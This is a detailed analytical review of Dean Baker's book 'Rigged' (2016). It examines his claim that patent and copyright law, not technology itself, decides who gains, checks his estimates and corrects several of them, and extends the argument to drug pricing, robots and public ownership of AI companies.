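# Dean Baker's "Rigged" (2016) and who captures the gains from technology

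## What does "Rigged" say decides who gains from technology?

Dean Baker's *Rigged* (2016) is about income inequality in the United States and the laws that Baker believes produced it. Baker, an American economist, co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, the Washington think tank that published the book. The center announced the book on 19 October 2016, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and offered the PDF free (*Dean Baker Publishes Latest Book on How the Economy is Rigged*, 2016). A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share the text with attribution, so Baker waived much of the copyright protection he criticises in the book.

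Between 1980 and 2007 the share of American income going to the top 1 percent of tax filers rose from 8.2 to 18.3 percent. Baker calls this shift upward redistribution and blames policy. Others who regret it often blame new technology and foreign competition, overlooking that people chose the terms on which both arrived. Baker starts from the observation that no market exists without rules, and that "neither God nor nature hands us a worked-out set of rules." Somebody has to decide what counts as property, which contracts the courts will enforce and how much unemployment the central bank will tolerate.

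If that is right, both sides of the usual American argument about inequality wrongly take market incomes as given. Conservatives want to leave those incomes alone and liberals want to tax and redistribute them, while Baker wants to change the rules that generate them. He concedes that conservatives are largely right that tampering with market outcomes causes inefficiency. He still sees a role for taxes and transfers, but doubts they can keep up while the rules push income upward. His first example is trade, where American negotiators could have chosen different policies. They made it easy for companies to manufacture abroad and ship the goods home, which put US factory workers in competition with people on far lower pay, but did little to help foreign doctors practise in the United States.

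### Rent and the counterfeiter

Rules can create what economists call rent, which is income above what it takes to get the work done or the product supplied. Baker gives the example of a drug that would sell for $20 a prescription in a free market but sells for $200 because its maker holds a patent, a time-limited legal monopoly on an invention. The patent adds $180 to the price, but some of that may pay for the research behind the drug, so not all of it is necessarily rent. In chapter 5 he therefore narrows the term to the extra cost society bears because the patent system is not the best available way of paying for research. If another scheme could have paid for the same research at, say, $50 a prescription, the rent would be $130.

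To show that rents come at other people's expense, Baker imagines a counterfeiter who prints $1 billion a year in undetectable bills. The man produces nothing, so whatever he buys is unavailable to anyone else, even though he seems to help the country by hiring people to look after his house and grounds, buying cars and boats, and perhaps starting a foundation for children's health care. If the economy is at full employment, his spending bids up wages and the prices of scarce goods, and inflation rises. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responds by raising interest rates. Families then buy fewer homes and companies invest less until the drop in their spending offsets what the counterfeiter added, so he has in effect taxed everybody else.

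A chief executive who earns $30 million and adds $30 million to the country's output takes nothing from anyone, but one who earns that much and adds nothing gains at others' expense, as a counterfeiter does. Most high earners fall somewhere between, and Baker's test for them is whether someone else would do the job as well for less. If someone would do it for half the money, the public loses the other $15 million. Suppose unions organise another tenth of the workforce and win higher wages, while people at the top have enough market power to protect their own incomes against rising prices. Baker argues that the Federal Reserve will slow the economy to fight the resulting inflation, and other workers will lose what the union members gained. On this reasoning, broad wage growth requires a cut in top incomes.

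Baker notes an exception in a footnote. When the economy is below full employment, idle workers and factories can meet the counterfeiter's orders without taking anything from anyone, and he is "providing a public service", though a government that spent the same money on infrastructure or education would do it better. Chapter 3 describes an American economy persistently short of demand, but the exception still does not cover patent holders, for a reason Baker does not dwell on. The counterfeiter spends new money, whereas a drug company collects its $180 from a customer who would otherwise have spent most of it on something else, and the people who end up with it tend to save more. Baker cites an International Monetary Fund paper that put US consumption 3.5 percent lower as a result of four decades of upward redistribution.

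### Who "owns" a technology

Chapter 5 opens with a claim that Baker says people repeat in policy debates, that technology shifts income from those who work to those who own the technology. He accepts that the shift is mostly real but rejects the explanation, arguing that "the people who write the laws determine who owns the technology." The owner of a drug formula or a computer program holds a patent or a copyright (a time-limited legal monopoly on copying a creative work or software). Without that protection, any competent manufacturer could make the drug and anyone could copy the program. Congress lengthened these monopolies as they became more valuable, though it could have shortened them.

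Baker compares patents and copyrights to very large tariffs. Economists object to tariffs because they raise the price of imported goods, so some buyers go without and others pay too much. A patent raises the price of an invention in the same way, but by much more. If a drug would sell for $20 without a patent and sells for $200 with one, the patent is equivalent to a 900 percent tariff. Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, had a US list price of $84,000 for a three-month course, while Indian manufacturers sold good generic versions for $300 to $500, so the equivalent tariff was above 16,000 percent. Baker thinks economists who campaign against far smaller trade barriers should be at least as troubled by this.

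Baker's comparison of patents to tariffs is sound as a measure of cost, but it leaves out what the buyer gets in return. Unlike a tariff on existing shoes, a patent may be the reason a drug exists. Baker knows this and says that inventors deserve to be paid. His case therefore depends on evidence, which the comparison can't provide, that the patent system yields too little innovation for its price or that something cheaper would yield as much.

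Baker best illustrates how law steers technology by contrasting two industries threatened by digital technology. Digital cameras destroyed the market for photographic film. Kodak and Polaroid collapsed, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and nobody seriously proposed holding back digital cameras to protect them. Digital copying threatened record companies and film studios in much the same way, but Congress stepped in to help them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 set large fines and prison terms for wilful violations and made websites liable if they failed to remove material promptly after a copyright holder complained. Makers of digital audio recorders had already agreed, under pressure from lawsuits, to build in locks against copying. Baker mentions a Minnesota woman who was penalized $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

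A defender of copyright would reply that digital cameras offered a substitute for Kodak's film, while file sharers copied the record companies' own recordings, so a country can reasonably allow the first and forbid the second. This is a fair argument about which law is best, but anyone who makes it accepts that law made the difference, which is all Baker needs for his main point.

Baker also makes a stronger claim that is harder to accept, that moving money from people who work to people who own technology "was the purpose of the policy". By his own account, the explicit assumption behind the new laws was that stronger protection would bring enough extra innovation and creative work to outweigh the higher prices. Lawmakers may have been wrong about that, or listened too closely to the industries that stood to gain, without aiming to redistribute money upward.

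### Forty years of stronger protection, and some weaker

Baker lists ten legal changes between 1976 and 2006 that made patents and copyrights longer, broader or easier to enforce. Before 1976, copyright lasted at most 56 years, a 28-year term plus one 28-year renewal (his table has 58, apparently a slip). A 1976 act lengthened the renewal to bring the total to 75 years, and a 1998 act raised it to 95. Both acts applied to works already under copyright, which is hard to explain as an incentive because those works already existed. The list also includes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

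The main change to patents was in what they could cover. The Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980 (*Diamond v. Chakrabarty*) and opened the way to software patents in 1981 (*Diamond v. Diehr*). The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and companies patent what they discovered on government contracts. In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to hear patent appeals. When a patent's validity was disputed, the new court sided with the patent holder in two-thirds of cases, compared with one-third in the earlier appeals courts. In 1995 the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required member countries to adopt patent law on the US model. A 2006 US trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic went further and barred makers of generic drugs from relying on the original manufacturer's test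 data for a period, even where no patent applied.

Two of the ten entries contain errors that affect the argument. Baker's table counts the 20-year patent term that Congress adopted in the 1990s from the day a patent issues, while his text correctly counts it from filing. According to the USPTO, the federal patent office, patents applied for on or after 8 June 1995 expire 20 years after the filing date. The old term was 17 years from issue. Since approval took three years on average, by Baker's own figure, a typical patent expired at about the same time under either rule. Counting from issue makes the new term seem three years longer. Baker also credits the same law with extending patents whose approval took more than three years, but the USPTO's *Patent Term Guarantee Overview* attributes that guarantee to a separate act of 1999. The patent term therefore grew much less than the copyright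 term.

The other error is that Baker attributes *State Street*, the 1998 case that made business methods patentable, to the Supreme Court, when the Federal Circuit decided it. The patent covered a computer system for pooling the assets of several mutual funds and working out each fund's share every day. Judge Rich's opinion in *State Street Bank & Trust Co. v. Signature Financial Group, Inc* (1998) held that the system was eligible for a patent because the calculation produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", a share price. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 1999. The corrected entry fits Baker's story better, because the specialised court that he describes as friendly to patents widened their reach itself. But the ruling lacked the Supreme Court's authority, and the Supreme Court soon began to narrow what could be patented.

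When Baker writes in *Rigged* (2016) that patents can now cover life forms, business methods and software, he is describing the law at its most generous to patent holders. Three earlier Supreme Court rulings had limited their rights, and none is among the ten entries. *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) ended the near-automatic right of a winning patent holder to have a court halt the infringing product. In *Myriad* (2013), the court held that isolating a natural stretch of human DNA does not make it patentable, though DNA synthesised in a laboratory can be. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not a patentable invention. *Business Methods and State Street Bank*, a chapter in Digital Law Online's treatise on software law, now carries a notice that *Alice* "substantially changed" the law it describes.

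The account of ever stronger protection therefore stops being accurate for software, business methods and genes some years before the book appeared. It holds up better for drugs, which make up almost three-quarters of the savings Baker expects from replacing patents and copyrights, because an ordinary new drug compound remained as patentable as before. The three rulings also didn't change copyright terms or the trade agreements. They support Baker's more basic claim, since *Alice* changed who could charge for a piece of software without any change in the software.

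### Five areas and their price tags

Patents and copyrights are one of five areas in which Baker thinks the rules send income upward. The largest is macroeconomic policy. When central banks raise interest rates to hold down inflation, they slow hiring and weaken workers' bargaining position. Financial regulation lets banks and fund managers earn large sums from trading that does little for the rest of the economy. Corporate directors set chief executives' pay but largely owe their seats to the executives. The rules also shield doctors, dentists and lawyers from foreign and domestic competitors, a protection that factory workers lost. Near the end of the book, Baker adds up what changing the rules in each area might bring.

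| Change of rules | Low estimate ($ billion a year, 2016) | High estimate ($ billion a year, 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-employment policy | 1,115 | 2,300 |
| Less waste in finance | 460 | 636 |
| Replacing patents and copyrights | 217 | 434 |
| Reform of corporate governance | 90 | 145 |
| Opening the protected professions | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,982 | 3,715 |

Patents and copyrights supply 11 to 12 percent of the total, less than technology's prominence in the book might suggest. More than half comes from full employment. The high estimate for full employment assumes that the 2008 crash never happened or that the response was strong enough to restore output quickly. The low estimate closes about half the gap, and Baker calls even that "more realistic but still optimistic". If full employment is excluded, patents and copyrights account for a quarter to just under a third of the remainder,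 behind finance.

The total also mixes two kinds of gain. Full employment would produce additional goods and services, whereas most of the patent figure is money that buyers would keep at sellers' expense, just as the public gains at the counterfeiter's expense when he is caught. Baker warns that some of the benefit in every row would go to the top 1 percent. The low estimate for patents also calls for caution, because it is simply half the high one and is smaller than the saving on drugs alone in his most pessimistic calculation in chapter 5.

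### High pay, profits and the route between them

In chapter 2, Baker argues that American inequality grew through the high pay of chief executives, Wall Street traders and other top employees, not through profits. One would expect stronger patents to raise profits if companies own most of the valuable ones, but he finds no clear upward trend in the profit share, the part of corporate income that goes to owners instead of employees, from the mid-1970s until the recession that began in late 2007. The share did rise during the housing bubble, but largely because of bank profits that vanished in the crash. By then the top 1 percent had already made most of its gains, with its share of income rising from 8.2 percent in 1980 to 16.5 percent in 2000, so a later rise in profits cannot explain them. Baker therefore disagrees with the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First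 Century* ties inequality to a growing share of income for owners of capital, though he allows that Piketty's account fits Western Europe somewhat better.

"Rigged" partly explains how patent rents end up in people's pay. Baker writes that stronger protection raises a drug or entertainment company's profits, and that boards that seldom challenge their chief executives can let part of the money go to executive pay. The Bayh-Dole Act allowed researchers to start companies based on publicly funded work. Lawyers are the clearest case. About 155,000 of them, roughly 12 percent of the profession, worked on intellectual property in 2014, and partners in that field averaged $855,000 a year. Baker holds that demand for their services comes entirely from patents, copyrights and similar claims. Profits can also rise in one industry and fall in others while the overall profit share stays flat. Baker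 argues that Google's and Facebook's profits came mainly at the expense of older companies.

These routes are plausible, but Baker's estimate of $217 to $434 billion adds up what buyers would save and does not show whose income would fall. His evidence on the growth of patent rents does not help much either. He reports that rents on prescription drugs rose from 0.4 percent of GDP in 1975 to 2.3 percent in 2015, but 2.3 percent is roughly everything Americans spent on prescription drugs, including manufacturing costs.

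Baker also infers from the flat profit share that competition is as strong as it was in the 1970s, and hence that companies would pass on a cut in top pay as lower prices. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company with a patent monopoly, because it has no competitor forcing it to pass on the savings. It could keep whatever it saved on executive pay, and only a weaker patent would bring the price down.

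Baker acknowledges that the pattern changed after 2008, when the profit share was unusually high and the top 1 percent's share of income levelled off. He estimated that the shift toward profits was costing workers about $570 billion a year, or 7.6 times the annual food stamp budget, which is more than his high estimate for patents and copyrights. He thought sustained high employment would probably reverse the shift and raise total pay by more than 6 percent, but in 2016 he judged it too early to know what the new pattern meant. Unemployment then fell below 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, but the reversal was at best partial, since corporate profits remained above their average share for the 1980s and 1990s and climbed again in 2021. His claim about high pay therefore describes the three decades before the crash better than the years since. For those later years, there is less need to explain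 how patent rents reached salaries, because some of the rent may have stayed in profits and gone to shareholders.

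## Do patents and copyrights repay their cost, and what would replace them?

If stronger patents had brought the extra innovation Congress expected, research spending or productivity growth should have picked up after the early 1980s. Baker relies mainly on the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who found that neither did. US patent approvals more than quadrupled between 1983 and 2010, yet research and development spending stayed near 2.5 percent of GDP, its level since the 1970s. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, was 1.2 percent a year in the 1970s and less than 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2009. Productivity did not grow noticeably faster in industries with more patents.

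Productivity slowed for many reasons, so comparing it before and after patents were strengthened can't show what weaker patents would have done. The number of patents is also a poor guide to their strength. Semiconductor firms in the 1980s and 1990s collected them mainly to use in lawsuits and settlement negotiations. Still, anyone who expected stronger patents to visibly raise growth has to explain why no such rise appeared.

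In *Rents and Inefficiency in the Patent and Copyright System* (2016), the working paper behind the chapter, Baker compared 19 rich countries from 1965 to 2010 to test whether growth was faster where a standard index rated patent law as stronger. He used five measures of growth and ran each four ways, with and without controls for country and period. In 17 of the 20 results, stronger patents went with slower growth. The paper's summary is wrong to call most of the results "highly significant", because at most seven reach the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

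The most demanding version compares each country with itself over time and removes changes common to all countries. Removing those changes matters because rich countries strengthened their patent laws in the same decades in which their growth slowed. Three of the five results are close to zero. The other two use alternative measures of productivity and have opposite signs, and only the negative one is significant. Baker's description of his tests in the book as "far from conclusive" is about right.

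Other economists used the same index and got results more favourable to patents. Sunil Kanwar and Robert Evenson (2003) found that, among 32 countries in the 1980s, those with stronger patent laws spent a larger share of GDP on research. Walter Park (2003) linked stronger protection to higher research spending and labour productivity in 18 manufacturing industries. A later study of up to 72 countries, by Kim and colleagues (2008), confirmed the link to research in high-income countries but found no significant link to economic growth. In all these comparisons, the research may have led to the patent laws, because a country that already does a lot of research has more reason to pass strong ones. Lerner (2002), in *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, partly avoided this problem by examining 177 changes in patent policy across 60 countries. He found that stronger protection had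 few positive effects on patent applications from the country that adopted it. This supports Baker, though applications are only a rough measure of invention.

According to studies Baker cites, patents are worth as much to the companies that hold them as a subsidy of 5 to 15 percent of research spending in most industries, and about 30 percent in drugs. Managers of corporate laboratories said in a 2000 survey that secrecy and being first to market mattered more than patents. Baker concludes that most industries could manage with much weaker patents, but that drug research would need another source of money. The 30 percent figure is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that patents and related protections add more than $350 billion a year to American drug bills, since 30 percent of the industry's $50 billion research budget is only $15 billion. Some of the subsidy estimates are based on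 European patent renewals from the 1970s and 1980s, and probably understate what US drug patents later came to be worth.

Evidence on copyright is thinner. File sharing cut revenue from recorded music, which gave economists a rough test of weaker protection. Several studies found that the supply of new recordings rose anyway, and Joel Waldfogel (2011) found no decline in their quality, although digital equipment also made music cheaper to record in those years. Very long terms do little for most works, since only 1.7 percent of the books published in 1930 were still in print in 2001. Bestsellers last longer. In a sample from the 1920s, 41 percent were in print after 58 years, a finding Baker reported in the working paper but left out of the book.

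### Celera's contracts and actual gene patents

Baker writes that patents on DNA sequences slowed later innovation and product development by 20 to 30 percent, citing the economist Heidi Williams (2010). Williams did find a reduction of about that size, but she studied the effect of contracts, not patents. Celera, a private company racing the public Human Genome Project, had contracts that restricted how others could use and share its gene data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it and released the data. Genes that had been under Celera's contracts later attracted less research and yielded fewer diagnostic tests.

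Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) then studied actual gene patents. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so chance partly decides which genes are patented. They found no sizeable effect on later research or products. Surveys of laboratories have had mixed results. *Continental drift?*, an article on genetic testing in Europe, cites a 2001 survey in which 53 percent of US laboratories had decided against developing or performing a test because of a patent, but it also cites other US studies in which patents rarely hampered research.

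Baker's sentence therefore needs correcting, and his case against gene patents loses its strongest figure. But the Celera result suggests that restricting access to data slows research, which supports his proposal to require immediate publication from drug companies.

### Paying for drug research in advance

Baker would have the government pay for drug research up front and let any manufacturer sell the resulting drugs. The government would add about $50 billion a year to its existing medical research budget, which matches what the industry says it spends on research, and another $12 to $15 billion for medical equipment. Most of the money would go to private companies, including existing drug makers, under contracts of 10 to 15 years. The companies would choose their own lines of research and could subcontract. In return, they would publish findings as quickly as practical and release their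 inventions on copyleft terms, which let anyone use an invention if they share whatever they build from it under the same terms. Generic manufacturers could sell a new drug as soon as regulators approved it.

Trade agreements require the United States to keep offering 20-year patents, so companies could still patent drugs they had developed with their own money. Baker expects few to do so, because a publicly funded drug that worked about as well might go on sale at a generic price just as theirs reached the market.

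Companies with guaranteed money might waste it. Baker replies that contractors would need a good record to win another contract, and that openness would expose cheats. In a later column, *Why Are the Abundance Boys Scared to Talk About Patent Monopolies?*, he imagines a $20 billion, ten-year contract for colon cancer research. A company that pocketed the money would soon be found out because it would be posting nothing useful. He cites military contracting, SpaceX and Moderna's Covid vaccine as evidence that the government can buy innovation this way.

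Baker's rule of full openness deals with fraud better than with bad judgement. A contractor could post careful findings for ten years from a line of research that was never going to produce a drug, and officials would struggle to tell whether the cause was bad judgement or bad luck. The Pentagon can specify what a submarine must do, but Baker concedes that medical contracts would be vaguer. Moderna and SpaceX kept rights to much of their technology, so neither is a test of full openness.

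Another objection concerns taxes. C4SIF (2022), a website opposed to all patents, warns that extending Baker's scheme to every field covered by patents and other intellectual property might require $3.5 trillion or more a year in taxes and spending. But Baker limits the contracts to drugs and medical equipment. All US business research came to only about $300 billion in 2012. He calculates that cheaper drugs and equipment would save the government $139 billion a year, mostly through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Even in his most pessimistic case, research would require only about $97 billion.

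The savings would arrive late, however. Existing drugs would stay under patent, and Baker says a new drug can take 20 years to get from the laboratory to approval. The government would run larger deficits in the meantime. It would also need other rich countries to contribute, or Americans would be paying for everyone's research.

Partly for these reasons he suggests starting with clinical trials, the tests on human patients, which account for more than 60 percent of research spending. Trials follow standard procedures and typically take about eight years, so results would come sooner. The government could begin with a single field, such as cancer, and publish anonymised data on each patient, so doctors could check whether a drug works differently in, for example, women or people who take other medicines. However, somebody else would still own the compound. Baker accepts that contractors might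 have to buy the rights before testing, but he doesn't estimate the price. It would presumably be high if the owner could instead sell to a company that planned to charge patent prices.

### Shorter patents and a $100 credit

Outside health care, Baker would keep patents but pay companies to accept shorter ones. A company could claim a tax credit worth 10 to 15 percent of all its research spending if it opened its patents to others, on copyleft terms, after three to five years. He estimates that this would cost $16 to $29 billion a year, compared with $18 billion for the research credit it would replace. The extra $11 billion at the high end is less than the roughly $20 billion a year he estimates is spent on legal fees in patent lawsuits. If every company joined, the number of patents in force would fall by 75 to 85 percent.

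Baker worries mainly that companies will game the system, for example by claiming the credit through one subsidiary and taking 20-year patents through another. He would bind the whole company if any part of it took the credit. That closes the loophole but makes joining more expensive for a company with one very valuable patent. Baker expects few large companies to stay out, but the studies he cites find that a small share of patents accounts for most of the value. The owners of those patents have the strongest reason to stay out, and those patents cost buyers the most.

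For creative work, every adult could direct $100 of public money a year to writers, musicians, film makers or organisations that support them. Recipients would give up copyright protection until about five years after their last payment. If 90 percent of adults took part, the credit would raise more than $22 billion a year, which Baker says would "vastly exceed" what creative workers get through copyright. He adds a separate $500 million a year to commission 500 free textbooks. On his figures copyright is an expensive way to pay musicians, because each dollar that it adds to the price of recorded music costs buyers $1.22 once the loss to people who go without is included. If half of the added dollar reaches creative workers, every dollar they receive costs the public $2.44. (Baker writes "almost $2.00", apparently a slip that weakens his own case.)

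Fraud is the main objection here too, since friends could register as artists and swap credits. Baker would pay nothing to individuals who attract less than $3,000 or organisations that attract less than $10,000. He says it would take 40,000 people to steal as much through the credit as one rich donor can with a $1 million gift to a bogus charity. The correct number is about 4,000, which is still a lot of people to collude for $100 each.

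### The arithmetic of cheaper drugs

Baker's middle estimate of the savings on drugs starts from the $430 billion spent on them in 2016. He assumes the same drugs would cost 15 percent as much, or $64.5 billion, without patents or related protections, at what he calls free-market prices. Replacing the industry's research dollar for dollar would cost $50 billion.

430 − 64.5 − 50 = $315.5 billion a year

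If public research were less efficient, and it took $1.50 to replace each private dollar, the saving would fall by only $25 billion. The estimate depends far more on how much Americans spend on drugs and how far prices would drop. Baker took his spending figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agency that runs Medicare projected drug spending of only $342 billion, which would reduce the saving to about $241 billion. Baker also applies the 85 percent price cut to all drug spending, including generics, arguing that many generic makers still pay licence fees and that prices of the most expensive drugs would fall by more than 99 percent.

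The book then adds the deadweight loss, which is the benefit lost when people who would pay the production cost of a drug go without it because its price is higher. Its size depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly the quantity bought responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises purchases by about 0.5 percent. Baker specifies a constant elasticity, the same percentage response at every price. If E is spending, e the elasticity and f the free-market price as a fraction of the current one, the loss is

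E × [(1 − f^(1−e)) / (1 − e) − (1 − f)]

The first term in the brackets is buyers' total gain from the lower price. The second is what they would save on drugs they already buy, which cancels out because sellers would lose the same amount. With E set to the book's $450 billion, the formula gives much smaller losses than Baker reports. The right-hand column is this reference's own calculation.

| Free-market price (share of current price) | Elasticity | Deadweight loss in the book ($ billion) | Recalculated ($ billion) |
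|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.15 | 90.8 | 49.6 |
| 10 percent | 0.25 | 171.2 | 88.3 |
| 10 percent | 0.5 | 475.7 | 210.4 |
| 20 percent | 0.15 | 60.1 | 34.6 |
| 20 percent | 0.25 | 109.0 | 60.6 |
| 20 percent | 0.5 | 271.9 | 137.5 |

The formula 220 × (f^(−e) − 1) reproduces all six of the book's figures. The 220 is half of the $440 billion that Baker gives for drug spending at one point in the working paper, so he seems to have measured the loss as a triangle with the extra quantity as its base and the full price as its height. The height should be the fall in price. A triangle also treats demand as a straight line, which adds a further error because, under constant elasticity, most of the extra purchases happen only once the price is very low, when each is worth little more than it costs to make.

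With the recalculated losses, the total gain on drugs drops from $825 billion to about $560 billion in the optimistic case, and from $456 billion to about $388 billion in the middle case. Even these estimates may be too high. Patients paid only about 14 percent of drug spending out of pocket, so the full price deters fewer of them than the calculation assumes. However, insurers ration expensive drugs in other ways.

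Baker's headline total of $434.6 billion, the high estimate for patents and copyrights in the book's final tally, excludes deadweight loss, so none of this affects it. About 73 percent of the total comes from drugs. Medical equipment adds $47 billion, and the remaining $72 billion comes from books, music, films, newspapers and cable television. The tally has no line for software. Baker deducted the cost of replacement research from the drug savings, but he did not deduct the cost of the $100 credit or the textbooks from the copyright savings. Deducting those too lowers the total to about $412 billion.

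### From $435 billion to a trillion

Baker (2018) almost doubled the book's estimate, to $827.4 billion, in a conference presentation titled *Is Intellectual Property the Root of all Evil?* New rows for computers, communications equipment, instruments and other medical products account for about $300 billion of the increase. Most of the rest comes from raising the assumed saving on newspapers, films and cable television from 20 percent to 80 percent. Baker gives no reason for this change in the slides. The estimated saving on drugs stayed at $315.5 billion.

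A working paper with the same title followed in October. In it, Baker (2018) added software, pesticides and fertiliser and wrote that the figure "likely approaches $1 trillion". In a later column, *Trump's Chaos May Allow for New Thinking on Patent and Copyrights*, he put it at more than $1 trillion a year, or $8,000 per household. In the abstract of another paper, *Intellectual Property and Inequality*, he called even $2 trillion very plausible for 2018.

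The later estimates rightly add software. But they measure the difference between protected and free-market prices without subtracting the cost of funding the research or creative work that the higher prices now support. They also count savings that Baker's own proposals would not deliver. The 2018 table shows buyers saving 60 percent on computers, but in the book Baker proposed keeping patents of three to five years on such products and did not expect their prices to collapse. The trillion-dollar figure is best read as a rough guess at how much money the rules govern, and it shouldn't replace the $434.6 billion as an estimate of what the public would save.

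### Drug prices in 2026

Drugs remain the best-documented part of the estimate, and his figures have grown. Baker now puts annual spending on drugs and other pharmaceutical products at more than $700 billion and their free-market cost at around $100 billion. He has also become more cautious about research, and thinks the government would need to triple or quadruple the roughly $50 billion a year it was spending on biomedical research, adding $100 to $150 billion. That would leave a net saving of $450 to $500 billion a year.

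Drug spending rose 1.8 percent in the year to July 2026, down from 7.6 percent the year before, according to *Trump's 600% Price Cuts on Drugs are Nowhere to Be Found* (Baker 2026). Baker credits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate prices for some expensive drugs that have no generic competition. The first ten negotiated prices took effect only in January 2026, halfway through that 12-month period, so they can explain only part of the slowdown. Fifteen more follow in January 2027. In November 2026 the government announced prices for another 13 drugs from 2028, with expected net savings of 45 percent, or $9.2 billion (Robinson 2026, *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs*). This third round is the first to include drugs that doctors administer in clinics (McCrear 2026, *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028*).

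Negotiation doesn't change the patents, and drug companies have become good at adding to them. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Patent thickets increase medical costs*, describes a study of 1,981 drugs approved between 1990 and 2019. Of the patents companies listed after approval, 96 percent covered features such as formulations and methods of use rather than the drug's chemical structure, and they delayed generic competition by an average of 6.1 years. A patent application costs about $13,000, while challenging a patent costs a generic maker about $6.2 million.

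In *Medicare for All* (November 2026), Baker still ranked ending patent monopolies on drugs and equipment as the most important way to lower the cost of health care inputs. He also estimates that the United States would save around $370 billion a year just by paying what other wealthy countries pay on average, and those countries grant drug patents too. Hard bargaining could therefore capture most of the saving without abolishing patents. But it would not replace the research money that high American prices now provide, as his contracts are meant to do.

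## How does the argument apply to robots and AI?

*Rigged* came out six years before ChatGPT, and its chapter on technology is mostly about drugs, software and entertainment. Baker's claim that lawmakers decide who owns a technology applies to robots and AI only by implication. He discusses new machines more directly in Chapter 7, on the professions, where he predicts that surgical robots and diagnostic tools could replace expensive specialists unless doctors control the rules.

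In medicine and law, the obstacle to sharing the gains from AI is professional licensing, not patents. American rules stop nurse practitioners from doing work they are competent to do, and reserve for lawyers some tasks that paralegals could handle. Median pay for physicians was above $250,000 when Baker wrote, and he estimated that cutting it to Western European levels would save close to $100 billion a year. A program that let a nurse make a specialist's diagnosis could deliver part of that saving. But if only a physician may sign the diagnosis, the physician can use the program to see more patients at the old fee and keep much of the gain. Law has the same problem. In *Is Chinese AI the Remedy to Inequality?* (2026), Baker writes that AI can do much of the work of preparing legal briefs, though he isn't sure that it will reduce the demand for lawyers.

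Baker makes his argument about robots in his columns. In 2015 he argued that technology is knowledge, which nobody inherently owns. In *How intellectual property rules help the rich and hurt the poor*, Baker (2016) imagined buying a household robot at a hardware store for a few hundred dollars. He saw no reason for robots to be expensive, since they probably need no rare materials and other robots could do most of the manufacturing. A cheap robot could clean, cook, mow the lawn and grow vegetables, so its owner would live well. If patents kept the price high, robots might take just as many jobs, but the gains would go to a small group, such as the executives and shareholders of a company that controlled self-driving cars.

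Baker's column doesn't explain how someone who has lost their wage but owns a robot would pay for land, energy and materials, which the robot can't make cheaper.

### A $200,000 robot

Suppose a hypothetical warehouse robot costs $20,000 to build but sells for $200,000 because its maker holds a patent. Over its life, the robot does work that would otherwise cost $250,000 in wages. The warehouse saves $50,000 on each robot, and the patent holder collects $180,000 above the production cost, a markup that ending the patent would reduce.

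When the patent ends, rival manufacturers push the price down to about $20,000 and the warehouse's gain rises to $230,000. The warehouse's owners can keep this gain if they have no close competitor, but if they compete with other warehouses that buy the same robots, they will have to pass most of it on to their customers. As with drugs, taxpayers would have to fund any research that the manufacturer had been funding from the higher price.

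Ending the patent on a robot spreads the gains from it, but more workers lose their jobs, and sooner. Those workers share in the gains only as customers. At the patented price of $200,000, the robot is worth buying only where it saves more than that in wages, but at $20,000 without the patent, it pays for itself in almost any job it can do. Baker's proposal works much better if the government also keeps the economy at full employment, as he recommends elsewhere in the book.

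Now suppose that the robot costs $180,000 to build and run, mostly for chips and electricity, and that the customer pays $200,000 in total to buy and run it. Ending the patent can lower that total by at most 10 percent. Buyers might save less, because new robot makers would bid against one another for scarce chips and the chipmaker could raise its price. The chipmaker may also have patents, but ending those would help only if other companies could make the chips. If only a few factories can make them, the price will stay high until someone builds more factories.

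### Shares in the machines

In *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015), the Harvard economist Richard Freeman proposed that workers own part of the machines that replace them, through employee share ownership and profit sharing, so that they receive income from the robots' work. Baker would rather change the laws that make the technology scarce. In the invented example, Baker's approach works well when the robot costs $20,000 to build, because competition leaves little profit to share. Freeman's works better when chips account for most of the cost, because the chipmaker's shareholders get part of the profit whether it comes from a patent or from a shortage of factories. But shares in one's own employer are little use to a worker who loses a job to another company's robots.

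Senator Bernie Sanders proposes something similar for the whole public in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock to a government fund. The People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that favours public ownership, values the stock at more than $1 trillion.

In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker objects that Sanders's plan would give President Trump power over more companies. He also believes that AI stocks are in a bubble, and that the fund would probably send more money to billionaires like Elon Musk. That last objection would make sense if the government were buying the shares, but Sanders would take them as a tax. The People's Policy Project replies to the objection about presidential power that Trump already pressures companies in which the government owns nothing, and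 has done little with the companies it does own.

Baker would give the public a stake as well. He wants every company, in AI or not, to give the government non-voting shares in proportion to the tax rate, for example 25 percent of its shares for a 25 percent tax. He proposed this in *Rigged* as a replacement for the corporate income tax because it would be harder to dodge. The government would receive the same dividends and buyback payments as other shareholders but have no say in running the company. Baker and Sanders disagree mainly about the size of the public's stake and whether it should carry votes. In November 2026, a group of economists and other intellectuals proposed giving control to AI companies' employees. Baker writes in *The Masses Against the Oligarchs* (2026) that he wouldn't necessarily trust the employees either, and puts more faith in strong liability laws with criminal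 penalties.

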